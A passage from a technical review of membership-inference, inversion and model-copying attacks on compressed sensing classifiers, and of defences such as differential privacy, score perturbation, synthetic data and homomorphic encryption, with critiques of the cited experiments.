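Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Bits for Privacy*, found a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy with very coarse weights than Fu and colleagues did. Their likelihood-ratio attack identified about 38% of the members of a 100-class image dataset at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With one quantisation method, that share fell to 22% at 2 bits and to 0.3% when each weight could take only three values. Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 62.4% in the three-value version, a substantial loss that still left the classifier usable. Zhang and colleagues rounded only the weights, whereas Fu and colleagues also rounded the numbers passed between layers, which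 may explain much of the difference.

Few products are likely to use weights this coarse. *CompLeak*, by Li, Gao and colleagues, reports that two widely used toolkits for mobile devices support quantisation during training only to 8 bits, and that the attacks work almost as well at 8 bits as on the original model.

Results conflict on whether pruning increases leakage. Duddu and colleagues found that pruned and retrained networks leaked more than the originals. Shang, Wang and colleagues report in *Defending Against Membership Inference Attacks on Iteratively Pruned Deep Neural Networks* that pruning a network in repeated rounds makes it memorise more. But when Li and colleagues removed 90% of an image classifier's weights and retrained the rest, the accuracy of their best attack on a single model fell slightly, from 66.9% to 64.6%.

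Retraining may explain the conflict, because engineers who prune a network then train it on its training data again to restore its accuracy. Li and colleagues tested retraining on only part of that data. When they used 90% of the records, one attack was right 59.2% of the time on those records and 57.2% of the time on the rest. When they used 10%, the figures were 61.8% and 56.6%. A manufacturer that saves time by retraining on data from only a few volunteers may therefore expose those volunteers more.

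Most of the networks in these experiments are far larger than those that run on a sensor. ResNet-18, which several of the studies used, has about 11 million weights, a thousand times as many as would fit in the 11 KB gesture network of Kankipati and colleagues. The medical results of Knolle and colleagues suggest that a network that is small from the start may memorise less, and Duddu and colleagues found limited leakage from two compact designs. But that benefit would come from having few weights, so a network of the same size on a server would have it too.

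Spiking networks are another candidate for low-power devices. Their units send brief pulses over a number of time steps instead of continuous values, and earlier work suggested that this made them harder to attack. In *On the Privacy Risks of Spiking Neural Networks*, presented at a 2025 ICLR workshop, Guan, Sharma and colleagues found that this advantage shrinks as the number of time steps grows, and concluded that the risk is comparable to that of ordinary networks. One possible reason is that more steps allow more distinct outputs. A unit observed for four steps can fire zero to four times, which gives five possible outputs, while 100 steps give 101.

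Shrinking a network can also interfere with model inversion without removing the information an attacker wants. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) tested an attack that adjusts an image step by step by following the network's gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the score. Rounding makes the score change in jumps and stay flat almost everywhere else, so the attack had no usable gradient on the 8-bit palmprint classifiers. Attacks that only query the network don't need a gradient. One of them recovered a recognisable identity 26% of the time from a 4-bit palmprint classifier specially tuned to resist inversion, compared with 54% for the original classifier. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 96.6%. The effect of 4-bit rounding differed markedly between faces, palms and irises, so these figures are a poor guide to gait.

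### Several versions of one model

A compressed network often leaks no more than its original, but an attacker who can query both learns much more. Li and colleagues found that compression tends to change the answers for training records more than those for new ones. Suppose a full-size network gives the correct person a probability of 0.97 for a training walk and 0.95 for a new walk. These values are hard to tell apart, but if the compressed version gives 0.90 and 0.94, the probability has fallen by 0.07 for the training walk and only 0.01 for the new one.

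The attack uses this pattern by training on pairs of prediction vectors, one from a full-size shadow model and one from a compressed shadow model. The table gives results, in percent, for an image classifier.

| Versions the attacker can query | Attack accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 66.9 | 3.4 |
| 8-bit only | 66.4 | 3.2 |
| Original and 90%-pruned | 79.9 | 25.5 |
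| Original and 8-bit | 91.1 | 81.0 |
| Original and eight compressed versions | 98.8 | 95.7 |
| Eight compressed versions without the original | 71.4 | 8.8 |

The conditions favour the attacker, who sees full prediction vectors, has similar data, and knows the network's design and how the provider compressed it. The 8-bit network was also trained further on the original data. Li and colleagues report that simply rounding a finished network adds the least leakage.

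In *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a provider that trains models for different tasks on one dataset. On photographs of faces labelled with age, gender and race, the best attack on a single model was right 73.4% of the time, and one that combined all three was right 86.9% of the time. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of members found rose from 5.1% to 10.5%. Returning only labels weakened the attacks but didn't remove the effect.

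Combining models works because likelihood ratios from independent evidence multiply. In the earlier example, the target's score was 6.5 times as likely if Ruth's walk was in the training data than if it wasn't. A second model with equally strong, independent evidence would raise the ratio to about 42. If one candidate in a hundred is in the training data, the chance that Ruth's walk is among them would rise from 6% with one model to 30% with both.

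Models trained on the same people are rarely independent, however. For two models that leak equally, the amplification formula of Huang and colleagues reduces to

α = 2 / (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between what the two models leak. The factor α is 2 for independent models but only 1.1 when ρ is 0.8. In tests on celebrity photographs, models that represented the data more differently from a gender classifier generally added more to an attack on it.

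None of these studies used radio data, so applying their findings to radio sensors is an inference. A manufacturer might train a fall detector and a gait identifier on the same 20 volunteers. Because their tasks differ, the two models together could expose the volunteers more than two similar gait identifiers would. If the manufacturer also sells a cheaper radar with a compressed copy of the same network, a customer who buys both versions has the kind of pair that Li and colleagues attacked. The customer would still need a data interface, or have to tamper with the hardware, to feed the same recording to both.

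Firmware updates create versions over time, and an attacker can keep an old unit offline. Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, explain the danger with averages. Suppose a factory model stored nothing but the average stride time of 20 volunteers, 1.10 seconds, and an update that adds one more person changes it to 1.11. The newcomer's stride time must be

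21 × 1.11 − 20 × 1.10 = 1.31 seconds

although neither average reveals it alone. Neural networks don't allow such an exact subtraction, but comparing scores before and after an update raised the accuracy of a membership attack on one set of clothing images from 52% to 79%. The risk was higher when the new data differed sharply from the old. An update that adds people with walking frames to a dataset of healthy volunteers could therefore expose the people it was meant to help.

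An update that adds no new people's data should reveal less. As a control, Li and colleagues retrained their uncompressed classifier with different settings. Attacks that compared the original with the retrained copies reached at most 72.7% accuracy, versus 91.1% with the 8-bit version.

### Learning at home

A device can also adapt to its users. If the hallway radar fine-tunes the factory network on walks by Ruth, Ines and Tom, the recordings can stay in the house, but they affect the weights and therefore the answers. A membership test could then also reveal whether a resident's walks were used in training. This matters most where enrolment itself is sensitive, as in a care home that enrols only residents with a history of falls.

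Personalisation may also let an attacker compare the model before and after it learned from a household. The attacker can buy a device with the factory model, and the installed model differs from it only through what it learned in the house. The attacker would still need detailed access to the installed device, and nobody seems to have measured how much this comparison would reveal for a radar.

Federated training lets many devices train a shared network without pooling their recordings. A server sends out the network, each device trains it on local data and returns the new weights, and the server averages them. *FedWiLoc* (2025) applies this to Wi-Fi access points, which train their own networks for locating devices and share only the parameters. The access points also make the location estimates, so no central server has to compute where a user is.

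The attacks on federated sensing described here were tested on data from worn or carried motion sensors. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Private Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition for Wearable Healthcare Devices*, tested an attack by a malicious server on five public datasets. The server saves each model that a chosen device sends back. It runs recordings known to come from that device, and others known to come from elsewhere, through the saved models and trains an attack classifier on the resulting prediction vectors. The classifier can then predict whether a recording of unknown origin came from that device. The attack works because a model trained on one person's movements makes very confident predictions on that person's data and less consistent ones on other people's. The attack's accuracy reached 92% in the most favourable case.

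That result measures how well the server can identify whose recording it has, which is different from determining whether the recording was in the training data. The leak is still serious, because a server that obtains an anonymous recording could trace it to a particular user.

A server can learn much more about each home than an outsider who queries the finished product. Suppose three homes return values of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 for one weight. The shared network gets the average, 0.5, and an outsider sees only how that average affects the answers. The server receives all three values and can link each one to the home that sent it. It can also run any number of inputs through each home's model, read every probability, and compare one round with the next. It faces none of the obstacles that the radio channel creates for a passer-by.

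Hiding the individual updates from the server would remove some of these advantages, but every participant would still receive the shared network. In *Preliminary Results on Sensitive Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition*, Presotto, Civitarese and Bettini attacked such a network using its internal values, with recordings of 60 people who carried phones in their trouser pockets. The attack gave people who took part in the training clearly higher membership scores than people who didn't. They call this a worst case because they trained the attack on some of the participants' own training data.

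The test also shares a flaw with some of the radio membership experiments. The attack was trained on 70% of the recordings of participants and non-participants and tested on the remaining recordings of the same people, so it could have succeeded by recognising them. It worked for walking but not for sitting, which Presotto and colleagues attribute to people sitting in much the same way. Recognition of individuals would explain this difference at least as well as memorisation by the shared network. Here too, retraining with the two groups swapped would distinguish the two explanations.

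## Which defences reduce the leakage, and what they cost

### Giving out less

Sending only a hard label reduces leakage without extra computation. If a hallway radar sends the name "Ruth" instead of four probabilities, an attacker can no longer use the scores to solve for the model's weights or reconstruct a particular walk. The attacker can still search for the decision boundary and run label-only membership tests, though these usually take many more queries. Hard labels do not protect against the first over-the-air attack by Shi and Sagduyu, which uses only admission decisions.

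A device can instead return only the few highest scores. This gave little protection against RFInv, which worked nearly as well with a quarter of the scores. Truncation should do even less against a simple membership test, which relies on the probability of the correct class, because that is usually the highest score and so is still returned.

Rate limits slow down an attacker's queries. Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis (2026), in *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence*, measured how much extra queries helped an attacker copy a classifier of sensor recordings from a vehicle part. The classifier had two classes, returned only labels, and was about 72% accurate. An attacker who queried it with 198 recordings and 198 slightly altered versions of them built a copy that was about 57% accurate. Doubling both numbers raised the copy's accuracy to about 62%. Halving the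 queries therefore lowered accuracy by about five points, in a task where guessing gives about 50%.

A limit of 100 queries a day would stretch a label-only membership test of 2,500 queries to 25 days, unless the attacker opened more accounts. It would hardly affect a likelihood-ratio attack on a service that returns scores, since that attack can test a record with a single query to the target. Over the air, a limit of 100 walks a day would also affect the residents, because the radar would stop turning on the light for them once the limit was reached.

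### Changing the scores

Some recipients need scores, so Shi and Sagduyu designed a defence that alters the scores without changing the winning class. The provider first trains its own membership attack, the shadow attack m̂, which takes a signal X and its scores s and returns a probability of membership. Before sending the scores, the provider looks for altered scores that bring this probability close to 0.5. The target is 0.5 because an attacker could reverse the verdicts if the defence pushed every member towards 0 and every non-member towards 1.

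The altered scores must still be valid probabilities. The provider therefore works with numbers z, one per class, and converts them to probabilities with the softmax function, the usual last step of a classifier. It then minimises

|m̂(X, softmax(z)) − 0.5| + λ · max(max z_c − z_w, 0)

where w is the winning class and the inner maximum runs over all the other classes c. The second term is zero as long as the winner stays ahead. Otherwise it adds a penalty, weighted by λ. The search starts from the logarithms of the true scores and follows the gradient until m̂ is near 0.5 and the penalty is zero. Ruth's scores of 0.88, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.02 might become 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, for example, and the light would still come on at her brightness.

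In the experiment with 20 devices, the defence cut the attack's accuracy from 97.88% to 50% and the accuracy of the provider's shadow attack from 99% to 62%. The attack fell to 50% because it labelled every signal a member. The attacker had trained it on unaltered scores, and the altered scores all fell on the same side of its threshold. This result does not establish complete protection, because the altered scores may still have differed between members and non-members, in which case a new threshold would have restored some of the attack's accuracy.

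The shadow attack suggests that the altered scores still differed between members and non-members. It classified 82.75% of members as members, compared with 58.75% of non-members. An attacker who retrained on altered scores could look for the same difference, probably without any special effort. A provider that adopted this defence would send altered scores to everybody, so an eavesdropper would have only those to train on. Shi and Sagduyu didn't test such an attacker. In their other experiment, where the attack used decisions rather than scores, the defence reduced accuracy by only about 5%.

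The altered scores can't be safer than a hard label, because anyone who has them can find the highest-scoring class and run any attack that needs only the label. Altering the scores therefore makes sense only where somebody needs them. Shi and Sagduyu give the example of a wrongly refused device that adjusts its power or position until its score improves, but the defence makes the score less reliable for this. The device that runs the classifier must also run a gradient search for every answer, which takes far more computation than one pass through a small network.

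### Training with noise

All the defences so far fail if the attacker reads the model out of the device's memory, because he can then compute the true scores. Differentially private training changes the model instead. In ordinary training, each recording in a batch produces a gradient, a list of small corrections to the weights, and training updates the weights using the average gradient. Private training first shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. It then sums the gradients, adds random noise with a standard deviation of σC to each weight's total, and divides by the number of recordings. With C = 1, σ = 1 and 50 recordings in a batch, one recording can move the average by at most 0.02, and the noise in each weight also has a standard deviation of 0.02.

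The guarantee compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. For any set of outcomes S, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. Let S be the models for which an attack answers "member". The probability on the left is then the attack's true positive rate, because the record is in D, and the probability on the right is its false positive rate. It follows that

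TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

which *That which we call private* (2019) states as a limit on any membership test, however much computing power or auxiliary data the attacker has. In terms of odds, a "member" verdict can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε if δ is negligible. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) derives the corresponding limit on how certain the attacker can become. The table applies both limits, in percent.

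| ε | Most members found at a 1% false positive rate | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62.2 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88.1 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 54.6 | 98.2 | 35.5 |
| 8 | Almost 100 | Almost 100 | 96.8 |

A large ε gives a weak differential privacy guarantee. At ε = 8, it allows almost any amount of leakage, though the model may leak less than that. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that attackers can reach such limits in some cases but not necessarily in all. Measuring the actual leakage therefore requires attacking the model.

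The limit could also help to interpret the over-the-air membership attacks. Their verdicts multiplied the odds of membership by about 10 in one experiment and 102 in the other, while ε = 2 allows a factor of at most 7.4. If somebody retrained those classifiers at ε = 2 and the attacks still did as well, their success would have to come from recognising the devices or their signals, since the models couldn't reveal that much about a single record.

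Private training also has an advantage over every defence that acts only on the model's answers, because its guarantee covers anything computed from the model afterwards. An attacker who copies the weights or trains a surrogate on the model's answers learns no more about a training record than the guarantee permits.

### One window or one person

The differential privacy guarantee applies to a single record, which in radio sensing is often a window of a few seconds. If a volunteer contributed 100 windows and the manufacturer trained with ε = 0.5 per window, removing one window could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^0.5, or about 1.65. Removing all 100 could change it by a factor of up to e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹, which is too high a limit to give her any meaningful guarantee. By this calculation, the manufacturer would need ε = 0.005 per window to reach ε = 0.5 for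 the whole person.

Whoever trains the classifier can also treat each person as one record, by combining the gradients from all of that person's windows and shortening the result to the limit C. The noise then has to hide one contribution in 20 instead of one in 2,000, so for the same σ and with everybody in one batch, the noise in the average is 100 times as large. Recruiting more volunteers reduces this noise, but recording the same ones for longer doesn't, and studies of radio sensing seldom have even hundreds of people.

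The loss of accuracy varies widely even when the record is a single recording. Trieu and colleagues trained three networks on sensor data and raised σ from 0.1 to 0.7. The two smaller networks lost 1% to 2% of accuracy on heartbeat recordings and 13% to 18% on vehicle recordings, where the larger network lost 35%. Private training adds almost no overhead on the device, because the trained network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

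### Private training against copying

It is less obvious whether private training also makes a classifier harder to copy. The guarantee protects the training records but does not hide the decision boundary, though the noise added in training might make the boundary less regular or the classifier's answers less informative. Trieu and colleagues tested this with the copying attack described above, at noise levels from σ = 0.1 to σ = 2. Their attacker has taken over a device in the field, so he can query with realistic recordings but has none of the training data.

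They conclude that private training makes the attacker's queries less productive, but the measure they use, the gap in accuracy between the target and the copy, narrowed as the noise increased. When the attacker could use 30% of the test recordings, the gap fell from 9.7 percentage points at σ = 0.1 to 4.9 at σ = 1 and 2.4 at σ = 2. This was mainly because the target became less accurate. In the runs with half as many queries, its accuracy fell from about 72% to about 60% over the same range of noise.

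The accuracy gap between a target and its copy is a poor measure of how often the two agree. If the target is right 72% of the time and the copy 62%, they could agree on between 34% and 90% of recordings. A narrow gap at high noise could mean that the attacker copied the target well or that both models were close to guessing.

The target was most accurate at σ = 0.1, but ε was then between 10,000 and 100,000, too high for a meaningful privacy guarantee. Raising the noise to about σ = 0.5 brought ε below 10, and raising it to about σ = 1 brought ε to around 1.

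### Adding noise to radio data

A company that wants others to analyse its customers' recordings can add the noise to the data before sharing them. *Differentially Private Feature Release for Wireless Sensing* (Yilmaz, Aksoy and colleagues, 2025) does this with spectrogram features from Wi-Fi channel state information (CSI). The method limits the overall size of each window's features, divides them into blocks of neighbouring times and frequencies, and adds less noise to the blocks that matter more for the task. The data owner identifies these blocks by training a classifier and measuring how strongly its error depends on each point.

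The main test used WiMANS, a public dataset of six people doing nine activities, with up to five people in each three-second window. The first results column gives the macro-F1 score for recognising activities, which combines missed and false detections into a score for each activity and averages those scores. All results except the AUC are in percent.

| Released features | Activity score | Person identified | Location identified | Membership attack (AUC) |
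|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 86.4 | 82.5 | 71.2 | 0.713 |
| ε = 1 | 81.3 | 35.8 | 38.9 | 0.559 |
| ε = 0.5 | 78.2 | 27.1 | 29.7 | 0.531 |
| Guessing | – | 16.7 | 20.0 | 0.500 |

Carefully placed noise greatly reduced leakage and lowered the activity score by eight points. Uniform noise at ε = 0.5 lowered the score to 72.8 and left slightly more leakage, so the careful placement helped.

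The ε in the table covers only one window, as Yilmaz and colleagues state. They leave person-level protection as an extension that may need more noise. A device that released every three-second window would send 1,200 an hour, and simple addition would bring the total to ε = 600 for someone who stayed in the room for that hour. The method's tighter accounting gives a smaller total, but the total still grows with every release. Yilmaz and colleagues suggest that a device could stop releasing data when the total reaches a fixed limit, but this would also stop the sensing service that depends on the data.

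Even for one window, the stated ε is hard to reconcile with the results. The noise is supposed to make any two windows hard to tell apart, including one of walking and one of lying down. At ε = 0.5, someone who receives one of the two, with equal probability, should be able to identify it at most 62% of the time. Yet a classifier got 83.5% of the activity labels right. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a window can contain several people and activities, but features that still support nine-way recognition this well probably reveal more than ε = 0.5 allows. One possible reason is that the owner uses the private window and its label to choose where to add less noise, and the calculation of ε doesn't include what this choice reveals.

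The low AUC is better evidence than the ε, but it comes from an attack with only four shadow models, far fewer than the strongest attacks use. Yilmaz and colleagues describe tests for single windows and for whole people but report one AUC for both.

Zakariyya and colleagues protect a radar activity classifier by adding noise at selected points of the spectrogram to hide the person's identity. To choose the points, they train a network to recognise both the activity and the person, then work out which points each decision depends on. With ε = 1.20, activity recognition improved from 83.3% to 96.7%, and the accuracy of an attack with ten shadow models fell from 64% to 40%.

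These percentages come from very few recordings. The dataset had 90 recordings of ten people, with 30 used for testing, so the improvement in recognition amounts to four more correct answers. The attack was tested on 25 members and 25 non-members. It classified 32 of the 50 correctly without the defence and 20 with it, and random guessing would get 20 or fewer right about one time in ten. If the 40% isn't chance, the defended model still leaks membership, because an attacker who reversed every verdict would be right 60% of the time. In the larger of two label-only tests, the undefended model resisted the attack slightly better than the defended one.

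Here too, ε doesn't limit what a whole recording reveals. The method chooses which points get noise by analysing the training data, and the other points reveal whatever they contain. The value of 1.20 describes only the noise at the chosen points.

### Sharing synthetic recordings

A manufacturer could also share synthetic recordings instead of real ones. In *Privacy-Preserving Wi-Fi Data Generation via Differential Privacy in Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues train a diffusion model on Wi-Fi recordings of gestures. This type of network learns to turn random noise into realistic data, which engineers can add to a small dataset to improve a classifier. But the model can memorise its training data, so the synthetic recordings may expose the real ones.

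Wang and colleagues trained gesture classifiers on data from several sources, then attacked the classifiers. Attack success rates are in percent, and the similarity index (SSIM) measures how closely generated spectrograms match real ones.

| Training data for the classifier | Attack success | Attack AUC | Similarity (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 97 | 0.99 | – |
| Ordinary generator | 84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
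| Hybrid generator | 72 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Fully private generator | 50 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

The fully private generator made the attack no better than guessing, but adding its data to real recordings didn't improve gesture recognition. As a compromise, the hybrid generator first trains on the recordings without protection, then continues with private training in some of its parts. During this second stage, a small second network removes part of the noise. Adding the hybrid generator's data raised gesture recognition by 2.6 percentage points, to 89%.

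The hybrid method gives no privacy guarantee for the original recordings, because its first stage trains on them without any privacy limit. Noise in a later stage can obscure what the generator memorised, but the formal guarantee covers only what the later stage learns. Wang and colleagues report no ε, so the evidence for the hybrid is the attack's success rate of 72%, which is still far above guessing. Training the first stage on public recordings and the second privately on the sensitive ones would avoid this problem, if suitable public recordings existed.

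### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption protects people whose radar data go to a server, because the server can calculate with numbers it can't read. Adding the encrypted forms of 2 and 3, for example, gives an encrypted 5, which only the owner of the key can decrypt. In the mmFHE system of Ahmed and colleagues, the device measures how strong the radar echoes are at each distance, encrypts the result and uploads it. The server does the remaining signal processing, runs the classifier and returns an encrypted answer.

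The server can add, multiply and shift encrypted numbers, but it can't compare them, so it can't simply pick the distance with the strongest echo. Instead, mmFHE raises the energy E_r at each distance r to a power γ and takes a weighted average:

r̂ = Σ r · E_r^γ / Σ E_r^γ

If the energies at positions 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 4 and 2, then γ = 2 gives weights of 1, 16 and 4 and an estimate of 1.14, close to the true peak at 1. A higher power brings the estimate closer but takes more multiplications, and each encrypted number can go through only a limited number of them. The classifier's units also have to square their input instead of setting negative values to zero.

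The table lists the resources needed to process one window, with a powerful graphics card as the server and a Raspberry Pi 4 as the device.

| | Breathing and heartbeat | Hand gestures |
|---|---|---|
| Length of window | 10 s | 3 s |
| Server time | 1.21 s | 5.76 s |
| Encryption on the Raspberry Pi | 0.84 s | 5.9 s |
| Upload per window | 22 MB | 156 MB |
| Keys, sent once | 1.4 GB | 2.7 GB |

With encryption, the breathing monitor can process data as fast as its sensor produces it, but the gesture recogniser is too slow. Both the device and the server take nearly twice as long as the gesture itself, and continuous use would require uploading over 400 megabits a second. Without encryption, the same gesture calculation takes 14 milliseconds.

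Encryption itself barely reduced accuracy. The encrypted gesture classifier was right 84.5% of the time, compared with 84.7% for the same calculation on unencrypted data. But a conventional method, which could use operations that encryption rules out, reached 95.0% on the same dataset. If a device can run an 11 KB network by itself, keeping the data on the device protects them from the server and takes a tiny fraction of the energy. Encryption is more useful for models too large for the sensor, though its energy use rises steeply with model size. Trieu and colleagues estimated that one encrypted answer took 1.1 watt-hours with a small network and 20 with a large one, compared with about 0.001 for privately trained versions of either.

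Encryption cannot hide what the final answer reveals, because someone has to decrypt the answer to use it. Ahmed and colleagues note this limit of their system and give the example of a decrypted heartbeat waveform, which may contain the same identifying signal that the encryption was protecting. The encrypted and unencrypted gesture classifiers agreed on 99.8% of test recordings, so an attacker who can submit recordings and see decrypted answers has nearly the same material for copying the model or testing membership as they would without encryption, but gets it more slowly.

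mmFHE may even leave the people whose recordings trained the model worse off. The server holds the classifier's weights unencrypted, so its operator can run any number of membership tests without querying anyone's device. Ahmed and colleagues treat the weights as public and say they contain no information about users. That is reasonable for customers, whose data arrive encrypted, but may not be true for the training volunteers. Protecting them would also require private training that treats all of a person's recordings as one record.
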